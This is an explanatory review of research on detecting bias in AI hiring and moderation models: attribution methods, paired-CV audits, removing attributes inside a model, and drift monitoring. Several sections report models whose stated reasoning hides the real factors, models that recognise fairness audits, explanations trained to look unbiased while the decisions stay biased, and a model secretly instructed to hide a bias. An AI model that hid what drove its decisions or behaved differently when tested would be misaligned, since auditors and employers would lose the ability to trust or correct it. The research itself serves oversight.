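Occlusion's success is partly circular. Occlusion removes the identity word and the measure of individual unfairness replaces it, so the two should correlate. Anyone who has a list of identity words can also measure the unfairness directly by replacing them, usually with fewer runs of the model than occlusion needs. Attribution is more valuable when the list is incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested this case by scoring only five pronouns (he, his, him, she and her) while measuring unfairness with 222 words for each gender, and the correlations barely changed. However, pronouns are an easy case because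 they are common and plainly gendered.

### Training a fairer model and choosing between models

The same scores can help to reduce bias. During training, a model normally adjusts its parameters to make a quantity called the loss, which measures its errors, as small as possible. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on identity words:

L = L(task) + α · L(debias)

L(debias) is the average reliance on identity words, and α sets its weight. They chose the α that best balanced accuracy and fairness on separate data.

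The most consistent benefit of this approach, across all methods and models, was a smaller gap in false negatives, which are toxic comments that the classifier lets through. Using integrated gradients to reduce BERT's racial bias cut the gap in the false negative rate between comments about black and white people from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only one point. Individual unfairness fell from 3.6 to 3.0 points. But the gap in the false positive rate, for harmless comments marked as toxic, rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, so a news site worried mainly about silencing one group would have made its problem worse. Each figure comes from the version tuned for that measure.

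Combining the penalty with older techniques brought individual unfairness close to zero in several cases. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these combined models, and a classifier that gave the same answer to every comment would also have zero unfairness.

Penalising attribution scores during training may suppress the scores but leave the bias in place. Wang and colleagues checked for this by repeating the first test on the retrained BERT models. Occlusion and most length-based methods still found biased predictions. Attention scores became much less informative, especially when the training had penalised attention. An organisation that uses one method to train a model should therefore use a different one to check it. The risk is greater if a developer wants to hide bias, because other researchers have shown that a model can be trained so that its explanations appear unbiased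 while its decisions remain biased.

Explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked seven versions of each older model and four of each chat model by their average reliance on identity words in a few hundred comments. They then compared this ranking with one based on individual unfairness on the test comments. Some explanation methods did well in some cases, but none consistently matched measuring unfairness directly on the same few hundred comments. For the chat models, the direct measurement reproduced the test ranking exactly.

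This result is consistent with the first because finding biased predictions means comparing scores from one model, while choosing a model means comparing scores from several. Wang and colleagues suggest that techniques for reducing bias change how a model's attribution scores behave, so a score of 0.2 in one version may not mean the same as 0.2 in another. An employer choosing between two screening models should therefore compare their decisions rather than their explanations.

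### Why the most faithful methods were not the most useful

Faithfulness is a natural criterion for choosing an explanation method, and researchers often measure it by deleting words. A faithful method has high comprehensiveness, which is the fall in the model's probability after they delete the highest-scoring words, and low sufficiency, which is the fall when they keep only those words.

These measures were a poor guide to how well a method's results correlated with unfairness. For BERT, DecompX was the most faithful method by both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 16.1, but its correlation with unfairness was 0.40. Occlusion without signs had a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and the highest correlation of all, 0.66. For Qwen3-4B, integrated gradients was more faithful with the mean than with the length, but its correlation was 0.04 with the mean and 0.25 with the length.

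Wang and colleagues give two reasons. First, faithfulness tests depend on the scores of all the words, but finding bias depends only on the scores of the identity words. A method can score 48 words of a 50-word comment correctly and still get the two identity words wrong. Second, faithfulness tests delete words, while measuring individual unfairness involves replacing them. As the coffee example showed, a model's output can change a lot when a word is deleted but hardly at all when it is replaced.

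Asking a model to identify its own bias needs less computation. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes or bias had influenced each of its 4,000 answers about race-related comments. It answered yes for 86, but those were fairer than the rest, with an average unfairness of 0.07 percentage points compared with 2.6. Asking it to name the five words that had most influenced its answer worked better. Unfairness averaged 3.6 points when the list included an identity word and 1.5 when it did not.

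Even this was much less accurate than using attribution scores. When Wang and colleagues flagged the half of the answers with the highest gradient scores, unfairness averaged 5.0 points in the flagged half and 0.1 in the other. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, judged whether Qwen3-4B's answers were biased better than Qwen3-4B itself did, but still worse than the gradient scores. Neither test let the models reason step by step, so the results are weak evidence about the longer reasoning that newer models write alongside their answers.

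### Explanations that vary by gender, word and position

Reviewers can compare explanations fairly only if the explanations are equally good for everyone. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for six methods on five models, the largest with 355 million parameters. The methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients, a version of each multiplied by the input, LIME and SHAP. Of their seven quality metrics, four measured faithfulness, two measured how far the scores concentrated on a few words, and one measured how much the scores changed after a slight change to the input.

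Dhaini and colleagues tested explanation methods on several kinds of text. Some sentences came in pairs that differed only in gender, such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". Others were pairs of stereotypes, or US criminal records written out as text. In 72.4% of the 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and random starting point, explanation quality differed between male and female inputs by more than chance would explain.

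The figure is less alarming than it sounds. The datasets contained thousands of sentences, so even tiny differences could be statistically significant. In 54.8% of combinations, the difference was at least a fifth of a standard deviation, which Dhaini and colleagues call considerable but statisticians usually call small. The differences were also most common when the model's task was to identify the gender in the sentence, which ordinary moderation and screening models don't do.

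Still, the differences did not disappear in the other tasks, and biased training data was not their only cause. Dhaini and colleagues trained two models from scratch on only the paired sentences, which treat men and women identically, and more than 80% of the runs still showed a difference. SHAP and LIME showed sizeable differences somewhat more often (59% and 57% of combinations) than plain gradients (51%) or integrated gradients (49%). If an employer compares the word scores for a man's and a woman's CV, part of any difference may therefore come from the explanation method. The correlations in Wang and colleagues' study don't show how much, because they are averages over the groups.

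Attribution methods are also biased towards certain words and positions. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, showed this by training models on generated sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks, labelled at random so that no word or position could help to predict the label. An unbiased method should then give its top score to each position about equally often.

Kamp and colleagues measured the unevenness of the six methods on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1, and none was entirely even. For sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients scored 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, a more recent model, where they strongly favoured the start of the text. On BERT and ModernBERT respectively, LIME scored 0.23 and 0.07, and integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. ModernBERT had weaker position preferences than BERT on average, but stronger preferences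 for particular words. The standard faithfulness measures were close to zero for every method and did not reveal the problem. Kamp and colleagues point out that these measures are unsuitable for a model that has learned nothing.

They then trained the models to detect statements about cause and effect, which the models learned almost perfectly. Each text's three sentences were presented in every possible order, so the explanations should have favoured no position. BERT's explanations favoured the last sentence, but the preferences were generally mild. For ModernBERT on texts with causal statements, the unevenness was 0.11 for a version of SHAP and 0.01 for LIME. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because there were three positions instead of 20, but they suggest that the problem is less serious when a model has clear evidence.

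CVs usually have the applicant's name at the top, so a method that favours the start of a text might highlight the name whether or not the model used it. Kamp and colleagues found that the method that disagreed most with the others was usually also the most biased. An auditor can therefore run several methods and be suspicious of the one that disagrees most with the rest, although agreement between methods does not prove that they are right.

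It can be hard to tell a fault in the explanation from a fault in the model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested SHAP on a toxicity classifier. In comments correctly marked as toxic, the SHAP scores clearly picked out the insults. In some false positives, the scores concentrated on a single swear word or political term that was harmless in context. *Beyond Accuracy* presents this as a weakness of SHAP, but the scores could equally be an accurate picture of a classifier that gives single words too much weight.

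### Whether explanations help people notice unfair decisions

The tests so far have mostly compared scores with other numbers, but in practice a person usually has to look at the scores and decide whether something is wrong. Wang and colleagues ran a small study of this task with six people and 48 comments about race. Participants saw highlighted words and rated from 1 to 5 how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with the measured unfairness at 0.43 for occlusion without signs, 0.40 for attention and 0.25 for KernelSHAP. For input times gradient, the correlations were 0.12 with the length and −0.08 with the mean.

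People found the length version of input times gradient the easiest to understand, even though it hardly helped them. The study had no condition in which people judged bias without an explanation, so its results can rank the methods but can't show that any of them is better than no explanation.

Larger studies that made that comparison had less encouraging results. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The participants saw the recommendation of a model biased against women, and 206 of them also saw how much each feature had contributed to that recommendation. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, and another used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

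The explanations helped people notice the bias when gender appeared in the list, but not when the model used the university. In both versions, people who saw explanations approved fewer women than people who didn't. They seem to have used the explanation to justify the model's recommendation, even when they recognised the model was unfair.

The explanations were accurate, so errors in them can't be why people made less equal decisions. The model was a logistic regression, in which each feature has a fixed weight, and the explanation showed each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This is the same as input times gradient for the model's score before conversion to a probability, and it is exact for such a simple model.

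Goyal and colleagues found that telling people more helped. They told participants that the model approved women much less often than men, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. People who had both pieces of information but no explanations noticed the university bias but did not make fairer decisions. Those who also had explanations noticed the bias and made fairer decisions. This matters for the CV model because CVs contain many features that can stand in for gender or ethnicity, such as colleges, clubs and career breaks, and a recruiter cannot tell from a highlighted word what it stands for.

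*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) applied LIME to text. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a recommendation from a model that made stereotyped errors. One group saw explanations that highlighted gendered words, and another saw explanations that highlighted words related to the job. The recommendations were identical across these groups.

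Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas, reports that highlighting either gendered words or words that looked relevant to the job did not make people more accurate or better at spotting wrong recommendations. People who saw gendered words highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model. They overrode correct recommendations as readily as wrong ones, but because they tended to do so against the stereotype, the gap in errors between men and women shrank. When the highlighted words looked relevant to the job, the gap grew, making the outcome less fair than with no explanation.

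A display can also reassure people without attribution scores. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani showed 83 people a model that predicted that every black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic information about the model's origin. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's data and similar past candidates. All the information was true, but none of it showed how the model worked.

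The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other two groups. Nobody fully worked out the rule. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the bias, so their result is a warning about explanation dashboards in general and not evidence against attribution.

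Two studies in which participants received a direct statement about bias had better results. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to make parole decisions. Participants showed less ethnic and gender bias when they had AI recommendations with a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias than when they decided alone, but the improvement over recommendations without the chart was marginal. Daish and colleagues had also balanced the recommendations to be fair and generated the bias figures at random, so the study tested how people react to a warning, not whether a real explanation method would give the right one.

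In *NoMatterXAI* (2024), people read a sentence stating how often a text classifier's decisions stayed the same when the genders in the text were changed. This helped them tell which of two classifiers was less biased. Such a sentence has an advantage over highlighted words because it summarises many decisions. A reviewer can't tell from one highlighted name whether the model generally treats the group associated with that name worse.

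### Short texts and modest models

All the tests of word scores used short texts, such as online comments, single sentences and brief biographies, which usually contain no more than two identity words. A CV may run to 600 words, with hints about gender, age and ethnicity throughout, and scoring it by occlusion would take about 600 runs of the model. Blanking out one hint would also change the model's output little if several others remained. If both "women's football club" and the name "Sarah" reveal the applicant's gender, each could get a low occlusion score even though the model relies on gender.

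The models were also small. The largest that Wang and colleagues explained had eight billion parameters, and Dhaini and colleagues and Kamp and colleagues used much smaller ones. Correlations were clearly lower for Qwen3-4B than for BERT. Wang and colleagues had trained BERT for the task but only prompted Qwen3-4B, so size may not be the reason. Still, these results are no reason to expect better results from the far larger models that companies now use.

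Wang and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before they answer. They found that, for these models, attribution methods assigned most of the credit for the answer to the model's reasoning rather than to the words of the comment. If a screening model writes two pages about an applicant before giving a score, an attribution method may trace the score to the sentence "the candidate lacks leadership experience". It would not show whether the applicant's name led the model to write that sentence.

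## Paired-input audits and what models leave out of their stated reasons

A paired-input audit only checks whether changing one attribute of the input changes the decision, so it does not rely on attribution scores or on the reasons the model gives.

Economists developed the method to study human employers, and it doesn't require employers to say why they rejected anyone. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). A later study of about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

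The method works even better on models than on employers. An employer might notice receiving the same CV under two names, but a model usually handles each request separately, so an auditor can submit both versions of thousands of CVs.

### Counting flipped decisions

Suppose an auditor gives the screening model 2,500 CVs, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The numbers are invented.

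| | Woman's version interviewed | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version interviewed | 1,000 | 50 |
| Man's version rejected | 90 | 1,360 |

The model interviews 1,090 of the women and 1,050 of the men, a gap of 40 in 2,500, or 1.6 percentage points. In 2,360 pairs both versions got the same decision, and these pairs are no help in telling which group the model favours. McNemar's test uses only the 140 pairs in which the decision flipped. If the name had no effect, flips in either direction would be equally likely, and about 70 would go each way. With b flips one way and c the other, the statistic is

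χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (90 − 50)² / 140 = 11.4

A value this large corresponds to a p of about 0.0007, which means that if the name had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in about seven of every 10,000 audits.

This is strong evidence if the auditor tested only gender. But an auditor who tests 60 harmless attributes at the usual threshold of 0.05 should expect about three false alarms. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 60 attributes, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 60, or about 0.0008, and the result is still significant. For 100 attributes, it becomes 0.0005, and the same result is no longer significant.

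The choice of formula can matter too. Gao and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test that subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring. Here it gives a statistic of 10.9 and a p-value of about 0.001, which is not significant after correcting for 60 attributes. Auditors should therefore choose the formula and the list of attributes before seeing the results.

Random variation in a model's answers makes a bias harder to detect. If 540 decisions had flipped one way and 500 the other, the gap would still be 1.6 points, but the statistic would be only 1.5 and p about 0.2.

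### Biases that appear in realistic prompts

In some early audits of language models, a simple instruction not to discriminate almost eliminated race and gender gaps. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task.

Karvonen and Marks used just over 100 real CVs from information technology and changed the names to suggest a black or white man or woman. The models included the commercial systems GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four models with downloadable parameters: Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3, and Mistral Small 24B. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination, and they averaged the results over the four.

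With a simple prompt, the four downloadable models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in interview rates. Karvonen and Marks then added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. The three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking them to reason briefly first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that test, Karvonen and Marks had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

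The largest gaps were about 12 points. Every gap favoured black candidates over white ones or women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but their size was about the same after it was removed.

The prompts were still less realistic than an actual hiring process. A reader commenting on *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild*, a post about the study, objected that the prompts barely described the job. Karvonen agreed this was a fair point and explained that most of the CVs would have been a poor match for any specific job.

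Even so, the results suggest that if an employer audits its screening model with a short prompt and then deploys it with two pages of company information, the audit may reveal little about how the model behaves in use.

### Reasons that never mentioned race or gender

Karvonen and Marks also checked whether the models' stated reasoning would have revealed the bias. They searched it for relevant keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither method found any mention of race or gender.

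They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning mode in a setting where it selected black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 CVs, the decision flipped when the name changed. In all of these cases, the reasoning contained only ordinary remarks about the candidates' qualifications and didn't acknowledge race or gender.

### Removing an attribute inside the model

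Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every fragment of text. Attributes such as gender often correspond to a direction in these numbers. Moving the activations along the gender direction makes later layers treat the text as more male or more female. An activation probe can read such a direction, and their method overwrites it in each layer.

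1. Run the model on texts associated with two groups, such as men and women, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the neutral midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. When the model reads a CV, move each activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

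For example, if the averages lie at 4 and 2 along the gender direction, the midpoint is 3. The edit moves an activation at 4.3 or 1.9 to 3. Later layers can then no longer use this direction to distinguish men from women, while the parts of the activation at right angles to it stay the same. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender together.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using short, artificial decision scenarios, but the edit also worked on real CVs, which is encouraging. It worked even when the only clue to race was membership of the alumni network of a college such as Morehouse, where most students are black.

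To measure the cost, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The loss was negligible for two models but considerable for the smallest. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Neither result measures whether the edited models still choose good candidates. Karvonen and Marks also did not compare the edit with further training, which might work just as well.

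An employer that rents its model cannot apply the edit, which also works only on attributes that someone has thought to look for.

### Searching for biases nobody listed

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for attributes that might sway a model's decision. Its pipeline groups similar inputs and gives 30 examples to a language model, which proposes attributes without seeing the audited model's answers. A second model writes two versions of each input, one with more of the attribute and one with less. A third model rejected 42% of the attributes because the edits also changed something else.

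The audited model then makes a decision for each version, in batches that grow at each stage. The pipeline applies McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction and stops testing an attribute early if the evidence is already strong or is unlikely to become strong. This saved about a third of the requests.

The pipeline is meant to find biases that the audited model's reasoning leaves out. Before testing begins, it drops attributes that the model often cites in its ordinary answers. Another model then reads the audited model's reasoning for the flipped decisions, and the pipeline drops any attribute that more than 30% of these responses cite as a reason.

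Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The hidden biases they found shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic biases favoured minorities.

In one loan example, the two versions differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other on the stated grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Over the whole loan test, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In the cases where the decision changed between versions, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion.

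The search also found biases that earlier manual audits of these tasks had not covered. QwQ-32B accepted job applicants 4 percentage points more often if their CVs showed that they spoke Spanish, which the job description did not mention. Three models favoured loan applications in better English, and two favoured a formal tone. In one case, Gemma 3 27B approved a holiday loan when the applicant wrote formally but treated the same loan as a sign of poor priorities when the wording was casual.

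To check the pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide the bias. The pipeline found 85% of these planted biases and always got their direction right. But the instructions demanded a very strong bias. With typical sample sizes, the pipeline had an 80% chance of finding a natural bias that shifted decisions by about 4 to 5 points, so it probably missed many smaller ones.

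### How far stated reasoning can be trusted

Arcuschin and colleagues' results are less bleak than those of Karvonen and Marks, who found no mentions of the attribute at all. In many cases a model cited the attribute, and the pipeline dropped that attribute for this reason. Grok was especially likely to cite attributes, mentioning one related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

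However, a model may mention a factor without acknowledging that it influenced the decision. Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, and the pipeline still counted this as citing it. In the university task, the pipeline found no hidden biases in Grok, but Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the underlying biases were still there.

Other studies suggest that a model's stated reasoning leaves out some of what influences its answer. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was mostly below 0.6, so one usually accounted for no more than about a third of the variation in the other. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) classified more than 27,000 pieces of reasoning and found that many biased answers came without any openly biased statement. *Chain-of-Thought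 Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found a similar problem outside sensitive subjects. Models sometimes produced arguments that X was bigger than Y and, when asked separately, that Y was bigger than X.

An operator should therefore investigate when the reasoning cites an applicant's religion or gender, but should take little comfort when it doesn't.

### CVs without names

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in Singapore to see whether removing names from CVs prevents bias. They wrote 100 CVs without names, each for a real job advertisement. They then made 40 variants of each CV by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman, while keeping the qualifications the same.

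The models could still identify the groups. On a scale where 1 means perfect classification, they scored at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. Tan and colleagues then removed the details step by step for one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Its score for ethnicity was 0.97 with the languages included and 0.13 without any of the details. Identifying gender depended on several clues together, and the score was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, and 0.98 with all the details.

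The models also generally ranked CVs highest when the details suggested a Chinese or Caucasian applicant, and lowest when they suggested a Malay or Indian one. When the models scored each CV separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. By contrast, minorities and women usually had the advantage in the American-style audits above. An employer can't assume that a bias found in one country will have the same direction in another.

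The ranking of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, even though a recruiter might reasonably value a hobby, such as a robotics club, when it is relevant to the job. In a separate test that changed only the languages, the Chinese version won most often in all four models tested, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

Tan and colleagues also asked the models to write a short rationale before deciding. In direct comparisons, the average gap between the best and worst groups grew slightly, from 0.065 to 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically significant pattern, so writing a rationale did not reliably narrow the gap.

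### Audits of newer models

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, each on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a black- or white-sounding name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points. When its decisions differed within a pair, it favoured the white applicant 953 times and the black applicant 443 times. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white applicants. Nine favoured black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap.

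Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but only one model represents the older generation. The evidence that newer models differ from each other is stronger. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of black applicants, while Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had almost none.

Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested the most recent models, three of them commercial (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two with downloadable parameters (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). The models rated, approved or ranked job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for applicants with typically black and typically white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

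This is good evidence against a large bias under the conditions tested. But Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts and switched off the models' reasoning where they could, and the models Karvonen and Marks tested had also looked fair with simple prompts. Pooling five models can also hide a small bias in one of them. Gao and colleagues, who gave each model far more pairs, found that Qwen3.5-397B favoured black applicants by 1.0 point.

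Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models recognised obvious audits. When a prompt contained the same application under four names, they ranked all four equally. When asked later what the request had been for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. Still, an auditor learns little from a test in which a tie is the obvious answer, so it is better to send each version in a separate request that looks like ordinary work.

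### What a gap means

An edit may change more than the auditor intends. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gave otherwise identical CVs male or female names, titles and pronouns, along with stereotyped descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five older models estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Keita and colleagues then separated the two kinds of edit on 300 CVs. Where the names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for only a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

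Mistakes in matching can also produce a false gap. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests, which used reworded instructions, applicants with black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the applications differed between the two groups. When the researchers compared matching applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

Even a real effect may not be unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave the user to judge whether it is unfair. Good written English is a reasonable criterion for a job that involves writing to customers, but not obviously for a loan to someone with a sound income. Race and gender are easier to judge. Gao and colleagues argue that a preference in either direction violates equal treatment. An employer might want to offset past discrimination, but it should decide that for itself, within the law,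 rather than have it happen by accident because of how a vendor trained its model.

The direction of a gap can also depend on what the model is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that older models were more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but most of them recommended lower pay for the women. An employer that uses a model to shortlist applicants should therefore audit its shortlisting decisions.

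Recruiters should not be relied on to correct a biased model. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with a simulated biased AI and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Repeating the audit after an update

An audit covers one version of a model with one prompt, and an update can change the result. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training increased the advantage of female and black candidates and the disadvantage of disabled ones. A vendor can change that training without the employer knowing, and the model's explanations may sound just as reasonable afterwards.

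If the employer keeps a fixed set of paired CVs, it can run them through the old and new versions with its real prompt. Suppose the first audit gave 90 flips in favour of women and 50 in favour of men, and the second gives 70 each way. The gap has fallen from 1.6 points to zero. Each gap has a standard error of about 0.47 points, so the standard error of their difference is about 0.67 points if the two audits are independent. The change is 2.4 times that, which is fairly good evidence that the update made a difference. The employer could get this result by sending 5,000 requests to the new version before using it to assess real applicants.

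An audit should also break down its results by job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million real applications assessed by one vendor's algorithms, comparing outcomes between racial groups rather than using paired CVs. It found disparities in individual positions that disappeared when the data were combined.

The employer should keep auditing even after a result of zero. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that an internal measure of a user's expertise varied with race and gender, even though the reading level of the models' answers mostly did not. An association like this could start to affect decisions when the prompt or model changes, so the employer should repeat the audit whenever it changes its instructions or the vendor updates the model.

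## Laboratory tests of anomaly detection on model behaviour

An employer can repeat its audit after an update only if it knows the model has changed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a case from March 2023 in which developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's API noticed that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. Posts on developer forums revealed the change about a week after it began. Continuous monitoring should reveal such changes sooner and also catch attacks.

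Many monitors look for anomalies, meaning departures from what is normal. What counts as an anomaly depends on what the monitor measures.

### Volume and repetition

The simplest monitors don't read the text at all. They count each account's requests per hour and compare the count with that account's usual level:

z = (count − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a customer of the general assistant usually sends 400 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of 50. An hour with 700 requests has a z of 6, and a monitor that alerts above 3 would flag it. If the customer's traffic rises to only 450 requests an hour, z is 1 and the monitor stays silent, however long the rise lasts. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, solves this by adding up small excesses:

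Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

With k set to 0.5, each hour at 450 requests adds 0.5 to the sum, so the sum passes an alarm level of 5 in the eleventh hour.

Repetition is the share of an account's requests that are identical or nearly identical to earlier ones. Software can find near-copies by turning each request into an embedding and measuring how close the embeddings are. Someone trying to extract a model's behaviour may send thousands of variants of one query, but so may a shop that uses the assistant to write product descriptions.

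### Drift between two periods

To measure drift, an operator compares a whole batch of requests with an earlier batch. The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure in industry. The operator sorts requests into categories and compares each category's share in the reference period, pⱼ, with its share in the current period, qⱼ:

PSI = Σⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ) · ln(qⱼ / pⱼ)

The index is zero if the shares are identical, and a change in either direction increases it. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) simulates a banking chatbot that receives 5,000 requests in each of two weeks.

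| Request | Last week | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 25% | 33% | 0.022 |
| Block card | 22% | 22% | 0 |
| Transfer | 20% | 18% | 0.002 |
| Billing | 18% | 15% | 0.005 |
| Other | 15% | 12% | 0.007 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.036 |

The usual rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher requires action. The chatbot's 0.036 would therefore count as little change. But Ba points out that these limits have no statistical basis, because they don't account for the number of categories or the size of the samples.

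A better test multiplies the PSI by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of requests in the two periods. If nothing has changed, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of categories. With five categories, it should exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. The chatbot's result is 2,500 × 0.036, or about 91, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the shift. With only 100 requests in each period, the multiplier would be 50, and the PSI would have to exceed about 0.19 to pass the same threshold. The limit of 0.10 can therefore miss real shifts in large samples and flag chance variation in small ones.

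Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how many false alarms this causes by simulating 30 days of monitoring with daily batches of census records. All the batches came from the same data, so every alarm was false. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when a batch held 50 records, on 29 days when it held 100, and on an average of 1.6 days when it held 200. Batches of 300 or more records caused no false alarms. An employer that screens 50 CVs a day would have the same problem with small samples, although the study used census tables rather than text.

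The formula also works on a model's answers. For a quantity such as answer length, the operator can divide the baseline into bins that each hold an equal share of the answers. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) applies this approach to a system of several models. *Evaluation Blindness* recommends tracking answer length because a silent update does not produce error messages. If the answers shift while the requests stay the same, the operator has reason to suspect the model. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes how to measure drift in a product with hundreds of millions of users by comparing structured summaries of their messages, without reading the messages themselves.

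### Scores for a single conversation

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the i-th of N text fragments the probability pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

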